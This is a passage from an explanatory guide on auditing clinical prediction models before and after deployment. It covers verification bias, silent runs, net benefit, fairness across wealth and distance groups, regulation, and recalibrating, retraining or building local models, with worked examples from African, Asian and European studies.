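*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Doctors take a biopsy, the definitive test, from most people with an abnormal scan and from a few of the others.

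| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans had a biopsy, and five of them had cancer, which suggests about 50 cancers among all 400. With the same correction for people with abnormal scans, the scan detected about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%. Specificity rises from 58% to 91%, because most healthy people had normal scans and no biopsy.

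This correction works only if the 40 people are typical of the 400. If doctors chose them because they looked ill, the estimate of 50 missed cancers is too high. A health service should therefore pick at random which unflagged people to test.

It also needs to find enough missed cases. If two of the 40 biopsies had found cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and with one it would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test. The true AUC was 0.75, but the corrected estimates mostly fell between 0.58 and 0.86, about as imprecise as estimates from a study of 100 people who all had the test. They also re-examined a real study of a cervical cancer test, whose reported corrected sensitivity of 100% would have fallen to 70% with a single missed case.

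When a disease is rare, a service has to test many unflagged people to learn how many cases the model misses. In the Ugandan X-ray study by Sung and colleagues, the estimated sensitivity depended heavily on whether 1 or 3 in every 1,000 untested people were assumed to be ill. Testing 1,000 of them at random would find about one case or about three, too few to tell which rate is right. The service could instead test a random half of the people just below the threshold and a random one in 20 of those with the lowest scores, then count each case found in the first group as two and each case in the second as 20. This concentrates the tests where missed cases are likely to be.

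Some researchers use a statistical model to estimate the missing test results. *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening* did this for a Kenyan survey in which only 14.5% of the people with usable X-rays had a sputum test, but the results then depend on the statistical model's assumptions. Where a disease registry exists, a service can check whether the people it cleared appear there. Researchers often skip this check, even in richer countries. In the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, only seven of 13 studies linked women with negative results to a cancer registry.

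The definitive test can also miss cases, as a single sputum sample did in the South African households that Macpherson and colleagues studied. A health service should therefore audit a model against the most thorough test it can afford.

### Step 4: run the model silently

In a silent run, the software scores real patients and stores the results without showing them to staff. If staff saw the scores, they might treat the flagged patients and prevent the predicted illness, which would make useful predictions look wrong. A silent run also shows how often an input is missing when the score is due, for example because a laboratory result takes three days to arrive.

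The audit must save each input as it stood when the model made its prediction. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows why timing matters, using an early sepsis prediction model from Epic, the American medical records company. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays found 0.63. In another evaluation, the AUC was 0.62 when researchers counted every prediction made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47, no better than guessing, when they left out predictions made after staff had begun to plan treatment.

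The likely reason is that doctors order blood tests when they suspect sepsis, and the model treats the order as a sign of illness, so its score reflects a suspicion the doctor already has. Leaving out the later predictions also changes which patients remain in the test, so the size of the drop doesn't measure this effect exactly. An updated version of the model did only slightly worse in a similar check, falling from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

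A model that relies on laboratory tests could fail in a clinic where nurses order few of them because the laboratory is far away. An auditor should check where each important input comes from and whether it would be available when the clinic most needs the prediction.

How long a silent run takes depends on the outcome the model predicts. The district can compare its diabetes score with a blood test on the same day. A ten-year heart-risk score would need ten years, so a service has to use old records or check the score over a shorter period.

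### Step 5: measure ranking, calibration and errors at the threshold

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures and recommended reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, the spread of predicted risks among people with and without the condition, and a measure of usefulness such as net benefit. A calibration plot compares predicted and observed rates at each level of risk. It can show that a model is wrong near the threshold even when the E/O ratio for the whole sample is close to 1.

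One evaluation applied these measures to ADNEX in 894 women with ovarian tumours, 434 of whom had cancer. The AUC was 0.91, which is very good, but the total number of cancers the model predicted was only about 81% of the number that occurred. At a 10% risk threshold, it flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not.

Net benefit combines the good and the harm done by acting on the score:

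net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here n is the number of people, t is the threshold, a true positive is a flagged person who has the condition, and a false positive is a flagged person who does not. The last part of the formula is the weight on each false alarm. At a 10% threshold it is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one-ninth, so nine unnecessary operations cancel out one cancer that surgeons treat properly. For ADNEX:

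414 ÷ 894 − (164 ÷ 894) × 0.111 = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443

This figure means little until the auditor compares it with the net benefit of not using the model. Giving no one advanced surgery has a net benefit of 0. Giving it to all 894 women would treat all 434 cancers and 460 harmless tumours, for a net benefit of 0.485 − 0.057 = 0.428. The model's net benefit is 0.014 higher, which is equivalent to treating 14 more cancers per 1,000 women with no extra unnecessary surgery. The gain is modest for a model that ranks patients so well because almost half of these women had cancer, so advanced surgery for everyone was already a reasonable policy at this threshold.

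The result depends on the threshold, so Van Calster and colleagues recommend calculating net benefit across the range of thresholds that clinicians consider reasonable. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both alternatives at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

### Step 6: repeat the measurements for each group

The district now repeats step 5 for groups defined by wealth, travel time, rural or urban home, sex and HIV status. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a 2026 review, recommends reporting calibration, missed cases and net benefit for each group as well as overall accuracy. Suppose the district's score, like the Finnish one tested in South Africa, uses blood pressure medicine as an input. People who live far from the clinic seldom have a prescription, so the score underestimates their risk. The table shows the results per 1,000 people at a 10% threshold.

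| | Under an hour from the clinic | Over three hours away |
|---|---|---|
| People with undiagnosed diabetes | 40 | 150 |
| Flagged, with diabetes | 28 | 60 |
| Flagged, without diabetes | 122 | 140 |
| Net benefit of testing no one | 0 | 0 |
| Net benefit of testing everyone | −0.067 | 0.056 |
| Net benefit of using the model | 0.014 | 0.044 |

Near the clinic, the model is better than testing everyone or no one, but in the distant villages it is worse than testing everyone because it misses 90 of the 150 people with diabetes. The model could have the same C-statistic in both groups, so a health service that checked only how well it ranks patients could approve it for the whole district.

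Few researchers make this kind of comparison. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health AI. Of these, 90% grouped people by demographics such as sex, race or age, 19% by socio-economic variables and only 7% by income. Distance to care is not in their list of groupings. The search covered one database and required the phrase "bias mitigation", so the percentages are a rough guide to the field.

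The same team found an inexpensive way to decide which groups to check. They interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford's hospital system and asked who might be more likely to suffer harm. From the answers, they identified 11 groups, mostly defined by social circumstances or illness. In a few conversations, the district's community health workers might name seasonal farm workers or people who live across a river, groups that a standard list would leave out.

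### Two measures of poverty, two different gaps

An audit's findings can depend on which measure of poverty it uses. Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, trained models to predict dementia from the medical records of 3,041 people in Minnesota. They identified poorer people with the HOUSES index, which describes a person's own home, and with both the national and state rankings of the Area Deprivation Index, which describes the neighbourhood.

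Of the 652 people the housing index classed as poor, the national area index also classed 78 (12%) as poor, and the state area index 261 (40%). That is more overlap than chance would produce, since the two area indexes classed 4% and 25% of the whole group as poor, but each left out most of the 652.

The next table shows how much higher the balanced error rate was for poorer people than for richer people. This rate is the average of the share of people missed and the share wrongly flagged.

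| Type of model | National area index | State area index | Housing index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 8% | 30% | 8% |
| Logistic regression | 34% | 16% | 11% |

An audit of the random forest would find a small gap with the housing index and a large one with the state index. The national index gives the least reliable figures, because only 129 people counted as poor on it and about 40 of them were in the test group. The models did worse for poorer people overall on all three indices. On the housing index, however, they did at least as well for poorer women as for richer women.

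An audit should therefore use the measure that matches the decision. If the district will send blood-test teams to whole villages, it should compare villages. If it will offer transport money to individuals, it needs a measure of each household's wealth, such as an asset score with separate rural and urban versions. Checking the result against a second measure takes little extra work once the survey team has asked the questions.

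### Fairness criteria that can conflict

Suppose the audit finds a gap and the district wants to close it. It first has to decide what should be equal, and Roy and colleagues discuss three common answers:

- the model flags the same share of each group
- sensitivity and specificity are the same in each group
- predicted risks match observed rates in each group

These tests cannot all be met if the disease is more common in one group. An improved score might have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% both near the clinic and far from it. If 4% of people near the clinic have diabetes, a flagged person there has a 25% chance of having it. If 15% of people far away have it, the chance there is 59%. The district could adjust the thresholds to make these chances equal, but then sensitivity and specificity would differ between the two places. Without that adjustment, the score would flag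 13% of people near the clinic and 21% of those far away. This fails the first test, though few people would object to offering more diabetes testing where the disease is more common.

The most important criterion depends on the decision from step 1. If a flag leads to a cheap blood test, the serious harm is a missed case, so the district should look first at sensitivity, and at calibration because its threshold is a level of predicted risk. If a flag led to an unpleasant treatment, the share of healthy people flagged would matter more.

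### Step 7: decide, and set a date to repeat

The district should write down its rule for using the score before the results arrive. For example, it could adopt the score only where it has a higher net benefit than either testing everyone or testing no one, and treat the score's performance as unknown in any group with fewer than 50 cases. Under that rule, it would use the score near the clinic and test everyone in the distant villages until it has a better score. If a different threshold could solve the problem, a programme can look for one while it is running. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search for tuberculosis X-rays in a crowded part of Manila.

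Audits go out of date, so repeating them yearly is a reasonable default. An extra audit is reasonable after any software update, since Qin and colleagues found that thresholds vary between versions of the same X-ray product. A new laboratory test or the arrival of displaced people would also justify one. Automatic alarms for growing gaps between groups are a weak substitute for now. When Roy and colleagues tried one on simulated patients, a setting tuned on one group of patients did not carry over to others.

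### Checklists for studies and data

Three international checklists help a health service judge what a developer tells it. TRIPOD+AI lists what a report on a prediction model should contain, including a reason for the sample size, and recommends checking performance in subgroups. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps a reader judge whether a study's patients, inputs, outcome and analysis are likely to have biased its results. STANDING Together, published in late 2024, recommends that a dataset's documentation describe who is in it, who is missing and how its creators recorded characteristics such as ethnicity.

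A buyer can use these to ask the developer direct questions, such as how many cases came from rural clinics and who got the definitive test. A developer who has followed all three should be able to answer within a day. Even good answers describe only the developer's patients, so they can help a service reject a model but can't replace a local audit.

### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act classes many medical AI products as high-risk, along with systems that sort emergency patients or help public bodies decide who is eligible for health care. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias and take account of where people will use the systems. Organisations that use the systems must monitor them, and public bodies must assess how some of them would affect people's rights before first using them. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August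 2026, or August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

The United States has no equivalent general law. The Food and Drug Administration reviews software that counts as a medical device, but its authority does not cover some tools that let a doctor check the reasons for a recommendation. Since May 2025, a federal anti-discrimination rule has applied to health providers that receive federal money. They must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The list does not include income or distance, so a hospital could comply without comparing rich and poor patients.

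South Africa's medicines regulator, SAHPRA, oversees software that counts as a medical device. The country's data protection law, POPIA, restricts decisions that substantially affect a person and rest solely on automated profiling, including profiles of health or location. A score that a nurse reviews before acting probably falls outside that restriction. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 and Nigeria's of 2023 also limit fully automated decisions. None of the three laws requires anyone to test whether a model's accuracy varies with patients' wealth or distance from care. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, but it does not bind governments.

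Where the law doesn't require an audit, a health ministry can write one into the purchase contract. The contract can require the seller to allow a silent run, hand over the raw scores, and give notice before each software update.

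## How can a model be adapted, and when is it better to build a new one?

A model that fails a local audit may still be worth keeping, because a health service can often correct it with one number calculated from local data, without changing how the model works inside. The remedies below are listed in order of how much local data they need, starting with the least.

| Remedy | What it mends | What it cannot mend | Local cases needed |
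|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Too many or too few people flagged | Wrong risk percentages, poor ranking | About 100 |
| Correct the average risk | Predictions that are too high or too low overall | Poor ranking, errors that differ between groups | About 100 |
| Correct the slope | Predictions that are too extreme or too moderate | Poor ranking | 100 for a rough correction, 400 for a precise one |
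| Retrain some or all of the model | Inputs that matter more or less than they did elsewhere | A label that doesn't measure need | A handful for an easy image task, hundreds for a model of patient records |
| Train jointly across countries | Too few cases in any one country | The pull of whichever country supplies most of the data | Hundreds in each country |
| Build anew | The wrong label or unsuitable inputs | A shortage of good local data | At least seven per input, plus about 100 for testing |

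The case numbers are rough. The number for the threshold is based on estimating sensitivity to within about eight percentage points, and the number for the average risk is based on estimating the total number of cases to within about a fifth.

All six remedies depend on sound local records. In the hypothetical far village, 10% of people were ill but the clinic recorded only 3%. If a model correctly predicted 10%, adjusting it to match the clinic's records would make it wrong.

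### Moving the threshold

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, tested this remedy on a tool that screens emergency patients for COVID-19 using blood tests and vital signs. They trained a model at each of four English hospital groups and used it at the other three. Each model's threshold was meant to find 85% of cases. The table shows the average share of cases that the imported models found.

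| Where the models were used | Original threshold | Threshold reset on local patients |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 75.7% | 80.4% |
| Portsmouth | 67.2% | 79.2% |
| Birmingham | 71.0% | 88.3% |
| Bedfordshire | 86.2% | 86.2% |

Resetting the threshold recovered, on average across the four hospital groups, about a third of the missed cases (more than half in Birmingham, none in Bedfordshire), but it also produced more false alarms. It did not change the AUC, because every patient kept the same score. A hospital needs only the scores and some test results to do this, so it can reset the threshold of a commercial product even if the maker reveals nothing else. Separate thresholds for different groups are also possible, though in the Ugandan X-ray study using them identified only one or two more patients per 10,000 people.

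### Correcting the average risk

When Royce et al. tested the African Diabetes Risk Score in South Africa, 720 people had complete enough records. The score expected 15 of them to have diabetes, and blood tests found 100. The correction compares the odds, which are the number of people with the disease divided by the number without it:

- observed odds = 100 ÷ 620 = 0.161
- expected odds = 15 ÷ 705 = 0.0213
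- ratio = 0.161 ÷ 0.0213 = 7.58
- correction = natural logarithm of 7.58 = 2.03

The score is a logistic model, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and treats the total as the logarithm of a person's odds. Adding 2.03 to the constant therefore multiplies everyone's odds by 7.58. A woman with a predicted risk of 5% has odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.0526. Multiplying these by 7.58 gives corrected odds of 0.399, and a corrected risk of 0.399 ÷ 1.399, or about 28%.

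| Original risk | Original odds | Corrected odds | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.077 | 7% |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.399 | 28% |
| 20% | 0.250 | 1.895 | 65% |

Working with odds keeps every risk below 100%. Multiplying each risk by 100 ÷ 15 instead would turn a 20% risk into 133%.

Multiplying everybody's odds by the same number doesn't change their ranking, so the C-statistic stayed at 0.77. The best cut-off in the study moved from 1% to 8%, but this is almost the same point in the ranking, so a clinic would test nearly the same people. A service that tests the 500 people with the highest scores gains nothing from the correction. The correction matters if the threshold is a level of risk, if a nurse tells patients their percentage, or if a manager uses the predicted total to order test kits.

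With 100 cases, the correction is uncertain. The observed total could plausibly have been about 82 to 122, so the woman's corrected risk could be roughly 24% to 34%.

The formula above is also a shortcut, because it uses only the average prediction. It works for the African score because most of that score's predictions are low. Suppose a score gives half of a group a 98% risk and the other half 50%, when 14% of the whole group are ill. The shortcut lowers the average prediction from 74% to about 40%, which is still nearly three times too high. The full method keeps the weights fixed and uses software to find the constant that fits the local outcomes. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* describes this method for stroke patients. In this example, it would give the two halves risks of about 27% and 1%, which average 14%.

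### One correction for everybody

After the correction, the African score's ratio of expected to observed cases was 1.01 overall, but 1.13 for rural people and 0.89 for urban people. It predicted about 53 rural cases when there were 47, and about 47 urban cases when there were 53, so the errors cancelled out in the overall ratio. Gaps this small could be due to chance. The evidence is firmer for the Finnish score, whose ratio after correction, with diabetes defined by HbA1c, was 1.21 for people under 51 and 0.66 for older people.

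The same arithmetic applies to rich and poor, though Royce et al. did not compare them. In an invented district, a score predicts an average diabetes risk of 2% for both 1,000 better-off people and 1,000 poor people, but 8% of the better-off and 20% of the poor have diabetes, or 14% overall. A single correction raises both predicted averages to about 14%. The score then predicts about 140 cases in each group, but the better-off group has 80 and the poor group has 200. If the district tests people with a predicted risk of 15% or more, a poor person with the average score just misses the cutoff.

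The district could calculate a separate correction for each group, which amounts to adding poverty as an input. Poor people would then move up the list relative to the others. But each group would need about 100 cases of its own, and with far fewer the correction could do more harm than good. For a small group at obviously high risk, testing everyone may be better.

### Correcting the slope

A model can predict the right average risk while its individual predictions are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that predicts a risk close to 100% for patients who have the outcome 75% of the time, and close to zero for patients who have it 25% of the time. The usual remedy is to multiply the logarithm of each patient's predicted odds by a number called the calibration slope, and to adjust the constant. If the slope is 0.5 and the constant doesn't change, the corrected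 odds are the square root of the originals. A risk of 90% has odds of 9, which become 3, or a risk of 75%. A risk of 10% becomes 25%, and 50% stays at 50%. The order of patients again stays the same.

A Ugandan model tested in Kenya shows when this is necessary. Smart Triage sorts sick children into emergency, priority and non-urgent groups using nine inputs, such as temperature, heart rate and how worried the parent is. Its developers used data from a hospital in Jinja, Uganda. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* (Kigo, Kamau and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 5,003 children at two Kenyan hospitals and counted those who were admitted for more than a day, were referred elsewhere, were readmitted or died.

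| | Mbagathi | Kiambu |
|---|---|---|
| Children with the outcome | 226 of 2,539 | 112 of 2,464 |
| AUC | 0.826 | 0.784 |
| Correction to the constant | −1.51 | −1.31 |
| Calibration slope | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The model ranked children well at both hospitals but predicted far too much serious illness, so Kigo and colleagues cut the predicted odds to about a quarter of their original size. The corrected predictions fitted the outcomes at Kiambu but not at Mbagathi, probably because the correction changed only the average. The predictions at Mbagathi were also too spread out, with a calibration slope of 0.72.

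The study also shows why a hospital has to revisit its thresholds after any correction. Smart Triage classified a child as non-urgent at a risk of 8% or less, and as an emergency at 40% or more. After the correction at Mbagathi, only children with an original score above about 28% would still exceed 8%, so keeping the old thresholds would have moved many children from the priority queue to the non-urgent one. The team lowered the thresholds to 2.6% and 13%, which kept almost the same number of children in the emergency group.

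A service can also re-estimate every weight, but this often gains little. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, regular recalibration did at least as well as regular re-estimation, which often needed much more data to match it. However, correcting the constant alone is typically not enough if the original model came from a small sample, because its weights probably reflect quirks of that sample, according to *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI* describes a statistical test for choosing between these options, which keeps the original model unless the local data justify a new constant, a new slope or new weights.

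### Retraining a British model in Vietnam

If a model ranks local patients badly, changing its threshold, constant or slope cannot help. Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024) describe such a case in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, which tested an Oxford version of the COVID-19 tool at infectious disease hospitals in Ho Chi Minh City and Hanoi. The AUC in Hanoi was 0.515, barely better than guessing. At its original threshold, the model flagged 83% of the patients there who had COVID-19 and 84% of those who did not.

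The team then tried transfer learning, which starts from the weights the model learned in Oxford and adjusts them using local patients' data. Each hospital supplied the earliest 20% of its patients for retraining (364 in Ho Chi Minh City) and another 20% for choosing the threshold. For comparison, the team also built a model using only the same local patients. The next table compares the Vietnamese AUCs with those from the English study.

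| Hospital | Imported model, unchanged | Imported model, retrained locally | Model built locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 |
| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 |
| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 0.577 | 0.707 | 0.664 |
| Hanoi | 0.515 | 0.650 | 0.662 |

Retraining the model always worked better than using it unchanged, but not always better than building a local one. In the three English groups with more than 10,000 patients each, the local model did slightly better. In Bedfordshire, which had only 1,177 patients, the retrained model did better, but the difference could be due to chance. The retrained model was clearly better in Ho Chi Minh City, and the two were about equal in Hanoi. This pattern fits the idea that adapting an existing model helps most where local data are scarce, but six sites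 are too few to prove it.

Even the retrained models would be of little use in Vietnam. They correctly ruled out COVID-19 in only about a third to two-fifths of the patients who did not have it, probably because the task had changed. The English models had to distinguish COVID-19 from everything else that brings people to an emergency department, including broken legs. The Vietnamese patients were in intensive care, and many of those without COVID-19 had pneumonia or another serious infection. The study is therefore weaker evidence about moving models from rich countries to poorer ones than its title suggests, since the model might also have failed in a British infectious disease unit.

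The Vietnamese hospitals also did not routinely run some of the blood tests the model used, and leaving those tests out cut the AUC on British patients by 0.05 to 0.10, even before the model was tried in Vietnam. Some haemoglobin values were as low as 11 g/L, which is almost incompatible with life, probably because someone had entered them in grams per decilitre. Checking units is easy and should come before any retraining.

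Adapting an image model can take far fewer patients. Sendra-Balcells and colleagues retrained the Spanish pregnancy-scan model on about a dozen women in each African country, and also trained new models on those women's scans alone. The retrained model had an AUC of 0.99 in Malawi and 1.00 in Algeria, compared with 0.93 and 0.90 for the new models. In Uganda and Ghana the gap was about 0.01 or less, perhaps because the scans there showed only three body parts, making the task easier. Recognising a body part is simple, and a harder diagnosis would need more patients.

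### Training on several countries at once

Instead of adapting a finished model, hospitals in different countries can train one together. The risk is that the largest contributor's data dominate the training. Yang, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries*, trained COVID-19 models on 42,385 patient visits, of which 1,092 (2.6%) came from the hospital in Ho Chi Minh City and the rest from Britain. Avoiding mistakes on 1% of the British visits would count for more in training than avoiding them on a third of the Vietnamese visits.

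The team tried two ways to reduce the imbalance in a neural network. In adversarial training, they trained a second network to predict which hospital a patient came from, and trained the main network to make that prediction difficult. In reinforcement learning, the model received rewards for correct answers, and the rewards were set to discourage differences between hospitals. The team also tried leaving out respiratory rate, the input that differed most between the countries. The last column shows how much the false alarm rate varied between hospitals, where 0 means no variation.

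| Model | AUC in Ho Chi Minh City | Specificity in Ho Chi Minh City | Variation in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.723 | 17.0% | 0.246 |
| Without respiratory rate | 0.694 | 20.5% | 0.196 |
| Adversarial training | 0.757 | 22.7% | 0.227 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.781 | 23.9% | 0.204 |
| Decision trees (XGBoost), no correction | 0.836 | 15.9% | 0.264 |

Respiratory rate was both the input that differed most and the most informative one, so dropping it made the model's errors more even but its ranking of patients in Vietnam worse. Both special training methods improved the ranking, though the gain from adversarial training could be due to chance. But an ordinary set of decision trees, with no correction, ranked the Vietnamese patients best.

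The trees look unfair mainly because of their threshold. Yang and colleagues set one threshold for all the hospitals, using a sample in which about 1% of patients were Vietnamese. At that threshold, the trees found 98.9% of cases in Ho Chi Minh City but ruled out COVID-19 in almost nobody. Given the trees' AUC of 0.836, a local threshold that still found 90% of cases would probably have ruled out COVID-19 in about half of the patients without it. The study did not test this, the simplest remedy. Compared with the trees, the reinforcement-learning model correctly ruled out COVID-19 in about seven more patients, but missed about 13 more who had it. The test included only 364 Vietnamese patients, so all these figures are rough.

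Pooling data also had limited benefit in other studies. In the English study, a model trained on data from several hospital groups did no better than imported models used unchanged. Sendra-Balcells and colleagues found that mixing Spanish and African scans worked only with the right number of Spanish scans, usually 500 or 1,000, and took eight times as long as retraining.

### Childhood anaemia in 16 countries

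The largest test involving African countries used household surveys. In *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models*, Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026) predicted anaemia in 68,856 young children from 16 countries, ten of them African. The inputs included age, height, altitude, the mother's education and household wealth. The team trained each model on 15 countries and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every country. Most C-statistics fell between 0.58 and 0.69, and the team reported the worst results for Ghana and Liberia.

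Those two countries had different problems. The table compares models trained on data from a country's own children with models trained on data from the other 15 countries. Logistic regression is the simplest method in the study. TabPFN is a large model pre-trained on artificial data tables, and it predicts from examples without further training.

| Country tested | Logistic regression, own data | Logistic regression, other 15 | TabPFN, own data | TabPFN, other 15 |
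|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 0.674 | 0.668 | 0.680 | 0.593 |
| Liberia | 0.529 | 0.594 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| Gambia | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.720 | 0.645 |
| Mali | 0.669 | 0.663 | 0.684 | 0.645 |
| DR Congo | 0.639 | 0.622 | 0.652 | 0.591 |

In Liberia, models predicted badly wherever their training data came from, so transfer between countries was not the cause. In Ghana, logistic regression, the simple model, lost almost nothing when it was trained on data from abroad, while TabPFN lost 0.087. The uncertainty range for logistic regression in Ghana lies wholly above the others, although Brima and colleagues write that the choice of model mattered little and that the ranges always overlapped. Logistic regression also transferred better than TabPFN to nine of the ten African countries, but in Bolivia it scored 0.495, no better than guessing.

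Complex models may have learned patterns that hold only in the countries where the data were collected. Patterns involving the wealth score may be one example, because each survey sets that score relative to its own country's average.

The study also tested models trained only on local children. With fewer than about 200 of them, TabPFN ranked the children better than the other methods did, by 0.10 to 0.15 over logistic regression at the smallest sample sizes in Malawi and Gambia. The team did not add local children to the 15-country model, so the study can't show how much a small sample improves an imported one. In Ghana there was little to gain from local training, since the imported logistic model was within 0.006 of one trained on some 3,000 Ghanaian children.

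The bigger problem is that, even with local data, no model scored above 0.72 in any of the ten African countries. Brima and colleagues point out that the surveys lack direct measures of malaria and inherited blood conditions, which cause much of the anaemia in places such as Liberia and Sierra Leone. Adjusting a model's weights cannot make up for this missing information, so the useful remedy here is a new model with better inputs, such as malaria test results.

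### Importing or building

*'AI Is Not There to Replace a Physician'* (Whitehead, 2026) reports an expert's call for Africa to build health AI on local data. Royce et al. take nearly the opposite view of risk scores. They complain that researchers too readily reject an existing model and fit a new one, which discards the information in the first and leaves health workers unsure which to use.

Adapting a model is easiest to justify for images. The Singaporean eye-screening model was trained on 76,370 photographs, more than any Zambian clinic could have collected and labelled, and it still worked in Zambia. *Convolutional neural networks for medical imaging in resource-constrained settings*, a 2026 review, lists the usual obstacles to building such collections in poorer countries as a lack of digital systems, specialists and money. A health ministry that buys chest X-ray software can set its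 own threshold within months, whereas developing its own software could take years.

Collecting data takes time even for small models. The Kenyan test of Smart Triage employed three nurses and two timekeepers at each hospital and took about 20 months to record 338 serious outcomes. At that pace, collecting the 100 cases needed for a correction would take about six months.

Building a simple score takes less data than people tend to assume. Kigo and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 1,117 children, 64 of them with the outcome. Their formula is meant for developing a nine-input model, so the same sample would be the bare minimum for building one. Testing it would take about 100 more cases. A district with enough data to audit and correct an imported score therefore has nearly enough to build its own. Computing is a minor cost, as the logistic regressions in the anaemia study took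 less than a minute. The main expenses are blood tests, fieldworkers and someone who can do the analysis.

Building a new model is better when no suitable one exists to import. No foreign model uses the taxi fare to the nearest delivery facility to predict which women in Zanzibar will give birth at home. The Nigerian models of interrupted HIV treatment depend on that country's refill schedules and clinics. An imported model can also lack the most useful local input, as European genetic scores for cholesterol lack the PCSK9 variant.

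Ownership matters separately from accuracy when choosing between adapting a model and building a new one. A hospital can reset the threshold of a rented product, but retraining requires the model's weights, which the seller may keep. Brima and colleagues warn that relying on outside providers may conflict with national rules on where health data are kept and who can inspect clinical software. Joint training also requires deciding who holds the pooled records. Federated learning avoids part of that problem because hospitals exchange the model's weights and keep patient records on site, but Yang and colleagues note that every hospital has to take part at the same time.

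Adapting a model and building a new one can overlap. Nexus, the South African X-ray product, runs on a Google model. A model built in one African country may also need adapting for another. The African Diabetes Risk Score needed correcting in South Africa, and Smart Triage needed correcting in a country next to the one where it was built.

A district can use its own patients' data to choose between adapting an imported score and building a new model. With 250 cases, it could use 150 to correct the imported score and to fit a simple model of its own, then compare the two on the remaining 100. If the imported score's label is sound and the two perform equally well, the corrected score is the safer choice, because its weights were estimated from more patients. If the local model does better by more than chance would explain, or the imported score needs tests that the clinics can't run, the local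 model is the better choice.
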